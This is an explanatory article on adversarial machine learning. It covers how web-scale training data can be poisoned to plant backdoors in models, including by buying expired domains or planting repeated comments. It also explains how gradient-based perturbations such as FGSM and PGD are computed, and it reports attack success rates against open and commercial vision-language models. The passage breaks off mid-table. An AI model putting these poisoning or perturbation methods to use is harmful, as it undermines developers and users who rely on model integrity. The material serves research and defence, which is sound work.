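# Adversarial inputs, data poisoning and the difficulty of auditing the training data of large AI models

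## How large models are trained, and where an attacker can interfere

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against them. These attacks can work even when the code has no bugs. An attacker can alter the input to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model mistakes one object for another or gives an answer its developer trained it to withhold. An attacker can also plant material in the data before training, so that the developer unknowingly trains a fault into the model.

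*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Since then, developers have started to build many products on one large model, so a fault in that model can reach all of them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford, named such models "foundation models". Developers now also train them on text and images that automatic programs collect from the web, in amounts too large for any staff to review.

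### From the web to a working model

Most developers don't publish the details of how they train their models. *Institutional Books* (2026), a paper on preparing scanned books for training, reports that even open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) such as LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, GLM and Kimi come with little information about their training data. The clearest view of the process therefore comes from a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the final models. Commercial developers may well do parts of the training differently and at larger scale, but the order of the steps is fairly standard.

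Building a training set usually starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Makers of open datasets mostly take their pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes regular snapshots of a large part of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection used for Olmo 3, and all of the documents in two other open collections, DCLM and FineWeb. Anyone who can get text onto ordinary web pages therefore has a small chance of getting it into several training sets at once.

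Each page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. Text extraction software strips out the menus, layout and boilerplate, leaving plain text. Data curation then removes most of the crawl. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Rule-based filters cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut them to 12.8 billion and then 9.8 billion, about 4% of the original number. The rules concern things like document length, repeated passages, the ratio of symbols to words, and blocklisted addresses. A language filter keeps a page only if a small model puts the probability that it is English above 0.65, and another small model scores the remaining pages for quality. These filters are designed to remove junk, so a fluent paragraph containing a false claim can pass them all, and none of them establishes who wrote it or why.

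In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more likely. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need more than 30,000 years to read them all. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens that the team selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second on 50 to 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents.

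Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises on tasks where software can score the result. These datasets are far smaller, and the developer chooses them more carefully. Outsiders can still influence them because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, developers may deliberately gather examples and ratings from many people.

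Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. Pretraining and its two follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. A developer who discovers poisoned data late may have to train again from scratch, and the stages before post-training, which cost the most, also use the least-inspected data.

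The last stage is deployment, in which the developer either publishes the weights or keeps them on its own servers and sells access. Other companies then adapt the model and build products on it.

### What the model receives

A model receives an image as a list of numbers. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, with three per pixel giving the brightness of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can shift every number by a step or two without a person seeing any difference. A text is a list of tokens, which the software represents by their entry numbers in a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed slightly in this way, so the attacker has to replace, add or delete one, and a reader can often see the change.

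This difference explains why so much of the research concerns images. Pixel values are almost continuous, so an attacker can use the model's gradients, which are also used in training, to work out which way to change each one. Text requires a clumsier search. Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text, so what looks like a chatbot also has the weaknesses of image input.

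### Stored text and index datasets

Dataset makers distribute web-scale collections in two ways, and each gives an attacker different openings. Wikipedia and Common Crawl publish snapshots, which are stored copies of the content at a given moment, and everyone downloads the same copy. Other makers publish an index dataset, which contains only web addresses and some accompanying text. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses and captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and anyone who wants to train on them has to fetch each one from its original website. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, give storage cost, privacy and copyright as the reasons for publishing lists instead of images.

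An index dataset fixes each image's address and caption, but not the image itself. A developer downloads whatever the address returns months or years after the maker compiled the list, and can't tell whether the image has changed unless the maker also published a digital fingerprint of each file. Two teams that both report training on LAION-5B may therefore have trained on somewhat different images. A stored snapshot avoids this problem, but it preserves whatever was on the page when it was copied, including a malicious edit that a volunteer removed ten minutes later.

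### Two moments of attack

An attacker's first opportunity comes after training, when the model is in use. The attacker changes the model's input, not the model itself. In the standard example, a vision system classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone has slightly altered the sign's appearance. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example or adversarial input, and find it by optimisation, searching for the small change that most degrades the model's answer.

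The other opportunity comes before training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. One ordinary way to do this is to buy an expired web domain that hosted pictures listed in an index dataset. The buyer then decides which pictures new users of the dataset download for the corresponding captions. Poisoning can also work through repeated statements in ordinary text. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments could make a language model favour one car maker or vaccine manufacturer over its competitor, without any special signal in the user's question.

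A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds pictures with a small white square in the corner to a training set and labels all of them "speed limit". The trained model recognises ordinary road signs and passes its tests, but when a white square appears it reports a speed limit sign. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Control of the input can be easy to get with a language model, since the attacker may be a user who types the trigger. If the trigger is the name of a person or product, innocent users will type it themselves.

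The timing makes a big difference to the attacker. Someone who alters inputs needs access to each input that is supposed to fail, but can keep trying until something works. Someone who poisons web data acts once, perhaps years ahead and without ever touching the model, and doesn't know whether a crawler will collect the material or a filter will drop it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also uses the end of training to separate the two kinds of attack. Yet a backdoored model and a clean model under attack would look much the same to a user, with a small change in the input producing a very different output. The attacker planted the weakness in the backdoored model, but had to search the clean model for one that training had left there by accident.

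News reports often confuse two related kinds of attack with adversarial inputs and data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly, for instance before offering the model for download. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a deployed model will process. Neither requires changing the training data.

### Who the attacker is supposed to be

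A claim that an attack "works" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes between targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, and untargeted attacks, which succeed if it gives any wrong answer, so success rates for the two aren't comparable.

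The main distinction in what attackers know about a model is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Researchers call the many cases in between grey-box. White-box tests began as a way to measure the worst case by deliberately assuming an attacker with this much access. With open-weight models, anyone who can download the weights has that access. White-box attacks can also threaten closed models, because some attacks computed on an open model transfer, meaning that they also work on a model the attacker can only query.

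Full knowledge is a much stronger assumption for poisoning, because the attacker must also know the training set. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes white-box poisoning as a worst-case benchmark that real attackers often can't reach. The more worrying results come from studies that assume very little. Carlini and colleagues imagine a relatively unskilled person with little money who can change what a small number of web addresses return. This person has no inside knowledge, can't edit the captions or add or remove entries in the dataset's list of addresses, and gets no help from the people who maintain it. Their attack on index datasets also assumes that developers don't check downloaded files against the originals, and almost nobody was checking at the time of the study.

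Graf and colleagues assume even less access. Their attacker uses the web as any visitor does, doesn't know which pages a crawler will save, and never sees the developer's code, data or weights. But the attacker can run publicly released filtering software to check in advance whether a planted text would survive curation. This is a drawback of openness, because the same release that lets outside researchers trace Olmo 3's behaviour back to its training documents also helps attackers prepare. Secrecy isn't necessarily safer, since closed developers may rely on the same crawls and outsiders can't check how well they filter them.

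### The argument in four premises

Put together, these facts support a worry that is more specific than "AI models can be hacked". It rests on four premises:

1. Models fail on small changes to their input, changes that a person would overlook or consider harmless.
2. A small amount of planted training data can create such failures on purpose.
3. Nobody can inspect a web-scale dataset well enough to exclude planted material.
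4. Records of where the data came from do not yet fill the gap.

If all four premises hold, nobody, including the developer, can currently rule out a planted failure in a model trained on web data. If models are as sensitive to small changes as the first premise claims, testing the finished model reveals little about a trigger that nobody thought to try. Auditors therefore turn to the training data, or to its documentation when there is too much data to inspect.

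The claim about inspection depends heavily on how little planted data an attacker needs. If an attacker had to control 1% of a dataset, a random sample of a thousand documents would contain about ten bad ones, and a careful reader would have a decent chance of noticing. Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. If 250 were among the 9.8 billion documents that remained after the Olmo team removed duplicates, a random sample of a million would miss all of them about 97% of the time. A filter that targeted the right features could do far better than random sampling, but whether any filter does target them is an empirical question.

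The points in this argument already appeared in a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, but the report does not join them into one argument. Its security chapter discusses adversarial inputs and poisoned data together, as two ways in which a foundation model becomes a single point of failure for everything built on it, and compares the model's role to that of an operating system. The chapter says that large, uncurated web datasets make poisoning easier, and reports that the scale of the models of that time brought little gain in worst-case robustness. A separate chapter on data, by different authors, calls the field's documentation practices "ad-hoc", lists poisoned data among the quality problems, and leaves open how to track where data originally came from. The report is also more hopeful than the four premises, because the security chapter notes that a foundation model with strong protections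 could pass them on to every downstream product. Much of the later literature still treats the threats separately. For example, *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 706 papers, lists adversarial attacks, data poisoning and backdoors as separate entries in a taxonomy.

The four premises do not include the claim that anyone has done this to a deployed model. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues, who had good reason to look, knew of no real-world case of poisoning in a web-scale dataset. The danger may have been mostly theoretical at that time, but the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of this than it would be in most areas of security, because a successful backdoor produces no symptoms until someone uses the trigger.

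## What an adversarial input is and how it is computed

Take an image x that a model classifies correctly, and call the correct label y. An adversarial perturbation is a list of changes δ, one for each pixel value, that meets two conditions:

1. The model gives a wrong answer on the altered image: f(x + δ) ≠ y, where f(x) is the model's answer for x.
2. The change is small: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ and ε is the perturbation budget.

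The altered image x + δ is the adversarial input. It must be a valid image, so no pixel value may go below zero or above full brightness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses essentially the same definition as papers from a decade earlier. The definition does not specify how the attacker found δ or why the model errs.

### Measuring the size of a change

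Mathematicians call a measure of size like ‖δ‖ a norm. The most common one in this field is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε may change every value in the image, as long as none changes by more than ε.

Software usually rescales brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. At 1/255, each value can change by at most one step in either direction. At 4/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 124 to 132, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. At 8/255, it can become anything from 120 to 136. Most people won't notice a 4/255 change in an ordinary photograph, but an 8/255 change may show as faint grain in smooth areas like sky.

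Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify this norm by the way cameras store images. An image stored with 8 bits per value doesn't record differences smaller than one brightness step, so a sensible classifier shouldn't change its answer over a difference that small. This argument doesn't cover budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, which are justified by the looser claim that people can't see the change or don't care about it.

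Some studies instead use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay almost the same. All such norms are only rough measures of what people notice. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks identical, but the values along sharp edges change by far more than 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this limitation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and call better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

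### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

The definition above describes an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, where t is the wrong answer the attacker has chosen. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, because a model that resists them also resists targeted ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that papers proposing attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones. An untargeted success may not mean much when a dataset has many similar classes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a model that labels a German shepherd as a Doberman.

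A vision-language model answers in sentences, so researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) alter an image of one object so that the model describes another. They count a dog as completely replaced by a cat only when the model names the cat as the main object, confirms that a cat is present and denies that there is a dog. Requiring only that the model confirm a cat is present gives a much higher success rate on the same images.

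### The gradient-sign method

An attacker can compute δ with the same software that developers use for training. Training uses a loss L(x, y), which measures how badly the model does on input x when the correct answer is y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls.

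Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which for a 224 by 224 colour image is a list of 150,528 numbers g₁, g₂, … , g_d. The attacker can raise the loss by slightly brightening the values whose numbers are positive and darkening those whose numbers are negative.

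For a small enough change, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Under the L-infinity norm each value has its own allowance, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the full allowance. That gives

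δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient and "sign" replaces each of its entries by +1 or −1. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation, which costs about as much as one training step on a single image.

The method is exact for a linear model such as logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with this formula. They allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. That is a large change, but nearly all the pixels in these images are either ink or blank paper, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

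### Repeating the step

In a deep network the straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which sets any value outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, with a budget of eight brightness levels (8/255) and steps of two. A pixel value that starts at 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If its gradient stays positive, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then holds it there. If the gradient turns negative after two steps because the other pixels have changed, the value goes back down to 102.

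The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the search from several others. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong answer t and changes the input in the direction that lowers it. Zhang and colleagues use a similar procedure against vision-language models. Their loss measures the distance between the model's internal representations of the altered image and of a picture of the target. The attacker needs only a smoothly varying measure of how close the model is to the desired behaviour.

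A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found that the final loss was nearly the same every time, even though the altered images were quite different from one another. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this was somewhat too optimistic. They traced many failed searches to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct answer a probability extremely close to 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero and no longer shows the attacker how to change the image. On one CIFAR-10 model, dividing all the output scores by a constant made the same attack start working, even though the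 division itself changed none of the model's decisions.

### Why random noise rarely finds the bad direction

Counting a model's errors on images with random noise added is a poor way to measure how well it resists an attacker. A linear example shows why. The model's score is the sum of all d = 150,528 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size m that may be positive or negative. The model changes its answer when the score falls below a threshold.

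An attacker who knows the weights moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by εm, so the d changes together lower it by εmd. Random noise moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability. Most of the effects on the score cancel out, leaving a typical total of εm√d. The attacker's effect is therefore √d times as large, or about 388 times. To match an attacker who moves each value by one brightness step, random noise would typically have to move each value by about 388 steps, but the scale only goes up to 255.

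Now suppose the score is 10,000 εm above the threshold. Random noise typically moves the score by 388 εm, and the chance that it pushes the score across the threshold is less than one in 10¹⁴⁰. A tester could run noisy images through the model for a lifetime without seeing an error, even though changing about 7% of the pixel values would be enough for an attacker to cross the threshold.

The weights don't have to be equal. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved that under the L-infinity norm the gap is, up to a constant, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This equals √d for equal weights and 1 if the model uses only one pixel value. For randomly chosen weights it is about 0.8√d, or about 310 here. The result also applies to deep networks if the boundary between two answers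 is fairly flat near the image, and its predictions closely fitted VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014. Rounding images to three bits visibly damaged them but left the classifier's answer unchanged for most.

Adding random noise to the training data doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits normally and another on digits with noise as large as the attacker's budget. The normal network misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign inputs, and the noise-trained network misclassified 86.2%.

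The example only shows how different the worst case can be from the typical case. It doesn't establish that real networks fail because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it tested were less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that no change within the budget can make it misclassify. An ordinary network's robust accuracy can be far below its ordinary accuracy, which is measured without an attacker. Salvatore and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

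Nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying every allowed change. Even if each value can change by at most 1/255, a 224 by 224 image has three options for almost every one of its 150,528 values, which makes roughly 10⁷¹,⁸⁰⁰ possible images. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but if every attack fails, the model may be robust there or the attacks may have missed a change that would cause an error. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

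Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model shows how stronger attacks lower the upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven projected steps and 45.8% under twenty. Three years later, Croce and Hein's attack reduced it only slightly further, to 44.04%. This model has withstood later attacks unusually well.

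Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, another looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and the last uses random search guided by the model's scores, without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models, one of which fell from 64.25% to zero. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 models by 2022. The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack value next to the best-known value, since someone may later find a stronger attack.

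A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget causes a misclassification. For one small classifier of handwritten digits, a proof showed that robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%. That gap of 0.64 percentage points is about as narrow as such a measurement gets. In 2020, methods that came with proofs were still well behind those without them on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets.

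### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. A defence that has not been tested this way can look strong simply because it makes the standard attacks fail.

Suppose a developer cleans up each image before it reaches the model, using a filter that involves rounding or some other operation without a useful gradient. Projected gradient descent then fails because it has no useful gradient to follow. But the filter's output is nearly the same as its input, so Athalye and colleagues ran the real filter when computing the model's answer and treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference relied on damaged gradients of this general kind.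 Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

A defence can make attacks fail in testing without making the model more robust. This may have happened if a single large attack step works better than many small ones, if an attacker who can only query the model does better than one who can read its weights, or if attacks don't succeed more often when they are allowed to change the input more. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends checking for the last of these signs.

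Researchers learned from this, and by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences and reduced the accuracy of every one below the claimed level. Many of the original teams had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, which is hard to reconcile with a leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, call it only a minimum test. Its results are probably decent estimates for models whose robustness comes from training alone, but they are much less reliable when the defence adds filters, randomness or detectors.

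### Similar failures

Several other failures resemble adversarial inputs, and they often overlap in practice:

- Natural distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use, such as snow on the road or a new type of scanner. Nobody chose the difference to cause an error, and it can be large and obvious.
- Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to answer differently when someone changes the wording, layout or order of a request in a way that shouldn't matter. If someone searches through many wordings for one that fails, the result is an adversarial input.
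- Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model processes, doesn't depend on a small change, and the instructions may be long and perfectly readable.
- A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The term describes the goal, and the method can be an elaborate story or a slightly altered image.

*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists prompt injection and jailbreaking among the attacks that emerged with large vision-language models.

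The formal definition works well for photographs and small budgets but is less reliable elsewhere, because it assumes that y remains the right answer after the image is altered. Mądry and colleagues point out that with a budget above half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could recover the original label. The definition would still count this as a failure of the model. At 8/255 the assumption is usually safe, but a faint mark that differs from its background by only four brightness steps can disappear. If careful viewers would also change their answer, the image is not evidence of a gap between the model and people.

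A written label on an object causes the opposite problem. Someone sticks a note with the word "bus" on a bicycle, and the model reports a bus. The note changes some pixels from nearly black to nearly white, far beyond any L-infinity budget in common use, so the picture fails the formal test with that norm. It could pass with a norm that counts changed pixels, because the note covers little of the picture. It is still an adversarial input in the ordinary sense, because someone altered the scene on purpose and a person would still see a bicycle. If the word were part of an advertisement that happened to be there, the same mistake would be an ordinary error.

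Reworded questions are the hardest case, because no norm measures a change in meaning. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, while rewriting the whole question may not change it. Suppose a user changes "Is this medicine safe for children?" to "Is this medicine usually safe for children?" and the model's answer goes from no to yes. Both answers may be right. Someone has to judge whether the two questions have the same correct answer before counting this as a failure, and people will sometimes disagree. Success rates for attacks on text therefore depend partly on who judged the meaning and how strict they were.

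## How often current models fail on small changes to images and text

How often attacks on images succeed depends mainly on how much of the model the attacker can see. An attacker who has the weights of an open vision-language model can make it report the wrong object in a third to a half of photographs while changing each pixel value by at most four brightness steps. An attacker who can only query a commercial model usually needs eight to sixteen steps, but then succeeds more than half the time on several of the newest models. For text, the leading language models largely keep their accuracy on maths problems when researchers change the wording, while some open-weight models lose about half of theirs. The image and text figures aren't really comparable, because the image studies search for a change that causes an error, while the text studies mostly apply changes that the researchers chose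 in advance.

### Replacing one object with another

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model from Alibaba. They drew 469 pairs of photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and altered one photograph in each pair so that the model would report the contents of the other. The paired photographs ranged from closely related to almost unrelated. The researchers asked each question about an altered image in a separate conversation, so that one answer couldn't influence the next, and used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to mark the answers. In the table, complete replacement again means that the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original was.

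| Budget | Model confirms the new object | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The attack almost never achieved complete replacement at 1/255, but it did so for 72% of the images at 16/255. Qwen3-VL supplied the one-word label for each photograph before the attack, so these failures don't come from an earlier disagreement about what the photographs show. Nobody checked GPT-5.6 Sol's marking against human judgement, but that probably matters less here than elsewhere because most of the questions need only a single word or a yes or no.

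The gap between the two columns is large. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the new object in another 42.4% of the images but still reported the original object or named something else as the main one. Its descriptions often merged the two photographs into one plausible scene. In one case it described a tabby cat from the second photograph lying on the stone steps where the first showed a dog. A reader who can't see the picture has no reason to doubt such a description, so an attack that fails the strict test can still mislead people.

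The language part of Qwen3-VL receives the image as four streams of visual tokens, one from the end of the vision encoder and three from intermediate layers. The main attack tried to make all four match the second photograph. Matching only the three intermediate streams raised the rate of complete replacement at 4/255 from 38% to 50.1%, while matching only the final stream lowered it to 12.6%. The older Qwen2.5-VL was about as vulnerable to the main attack, with rates of 33.0% at 4/255 and 66.1% at 8/255. On LLaVA-1.5, a model from outside the Qwen family, the search hadn't converged after 500 steps and the paper gives no success rate, so it would be premature to assume that every vision-language model fails at these rates.

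These tests also strongly favoured the attacker, who could read the whole model and give it the altered image as a lossless file at exactly the resolution it uses internally. A website that compresses or resizes uploads would change many pixel values by as much as the attack did, and might well undo it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out these obstacles to learn how small a change could still replace what the model reports. Most earlier attacks needed changes of 8/255 or 16/255, but those changes also had to make the image work on a model the attacker couldn't read. The 4/255 result shows how sensitive Qwen3-VL is, but it is weak evidence of how often someone could fool the model through an ordinary app.

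### Why forcing a fixed answer stops working

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a more familiar attack, which alters the image until the model gives one chosen word, such as "cat", when asked for the main object. This attack reached about 24% complete replacement at 4/255, and quadrupling the budget to 16/255 left the rate about the same. It did well on the question it was built around and when the model was asked whether a cat was present. But when asked for a free description, the model mostly didn't make the cat its main subject, and it often still confirmed that there was a dog.

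Most of this happens because the attacker maximises only the probability of one word after one question. The loss doesn't penalise traces of the dog, which remain in the visual tokens and affect the answer when someone asks about the dog. An attack on the visual tokens avoids this problem, because moving a token towards the picture of the cat also moves it away from the picture of the dog.

The stopping rule may also contribute to the plateau. The researchers ended each fixed-word attack as soon as the chosen word became the model's most likely answer, because continuing damaged the model's language. Each step changed a pixel value by at most 0.5/255, so an attack that succeeded within eight steps never changed any value by more than 4/255, even if the budget allowed more. A larger budget could only help on images that needed a longer search, so a fixed-word attack with a different stopping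 rule might do better than 24%.

The researchers also adapted an attack called PA-Attack, which failed in the opposite way. At 16/255 it got Qwen3-VL to deny the original object in 31% of the images but to name the new one in fewer than 1%, and it never achieved complete replacement on a photograph. Complete replacement requires both erasing the old object and inserting the new one, and an attack can succeed at either without the other.

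### Video

Video was easier to attack. A budget of 1/255 was enough for complete replacement in 35.9% of 128 video pairs, and the model confirmed the new content in 70.3%. At 2/255, complete replacement reached 63.3%. In one failed case, the researchers altered a film scene so that Qwen3-VL would describe someone peeling a potato. It instead described a woman from the film peeling something with a knife outdoors. When asked for the main object, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither video.

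It isn't clear why video is so much easier to attack than photographs. Raising the sampling rate from 0.5 to 4 frames per second multiplied the number of visual tokens by five but changed the success rate by less than eight percentage points, so the extra tokens don't seem to be the main reason. The videos also came from a different dataset than the photographs, which could explain part of the difference. The fixed-word attack's success rate fell from about 17% to 6% with more frames, perhaps because each additional frame gives the model more evidence of the original scene.

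The practical obstacles are greater for video than for photographs. The attacker alters only the frames the model will sample, so a model that samples at a different rate may receive unaltered frames. Video platforms also usually re-encode uploads, and nobody has tested whether these one-step changes survive re-encoding.

### A robust model or a weak attack?

Some models look much harder to fool. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four small open models with 1,000 random pairs of photographs. They computed the changes using only the vision encoder, which took about 100 seconds per image on one GPU for the Qwen model. A separate language model then judged whether the attacked model's one-sentence description matched the target photograph.

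| Model | Targeted success, about 13/255 | Targeted success, about 51/255 | Untargeted success, about 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Granite-Vision peaked at 47.1% with a budget of about 26/255. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" to targeted attacks and suggest studying its architecture, but a weak attack seems the likelier explanation. The untargeted results show that small changes easily disrupt Phi-3.5-Vision's descriptions, even if the judge counted some harmless rewordings as failures. The attack could push the model away from the right description but couldn't steer it to a particular wrong one. The attack's targeted success also didn't rise when the budget quadrupled, which is a common sign that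 the search is failing.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL are another reason for doubt. Zini and colleagues' attack succeeded in only 9.2% of cases on the 3-billion-parameter version at 13/255. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's attack completely replaced the object in 66.1% of images on the 7-billion-parameter version, with a smaller budget and a stricter test. The models and photographs differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Zini and colleagues ran 50 steps instead of 500. Their pseudocode also moves along the raw gradient, although they write that they used the sign method. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a model with small gradients would have received an almost unchanged image and would look robust for that reason alone.

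The 47% attack success rate against Granite-Vision is more informative than the 2% rate against Phi-3.5-Vision, because a better attack might succeed more often against Phi, as other attacks have against Qwen.

### Commercial models

Attackers can't read the weights of commercial models, so they develop attacks on open vision encoders and rely on those attacks transferring to the commercial models. The open encoders are usually versions of CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. Many vision-language models contain a CLIP encoder or a similar one.

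*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 100 image pairs and a budget of 16/255. The attack computes each change on many overlapping crops of the image and averages the results, because changes that depend on one crop tend not to transfer. The table compares three definitions of success for this attack.

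| Model | Judged similar to the target | About half of the target's keywords | All of the target's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
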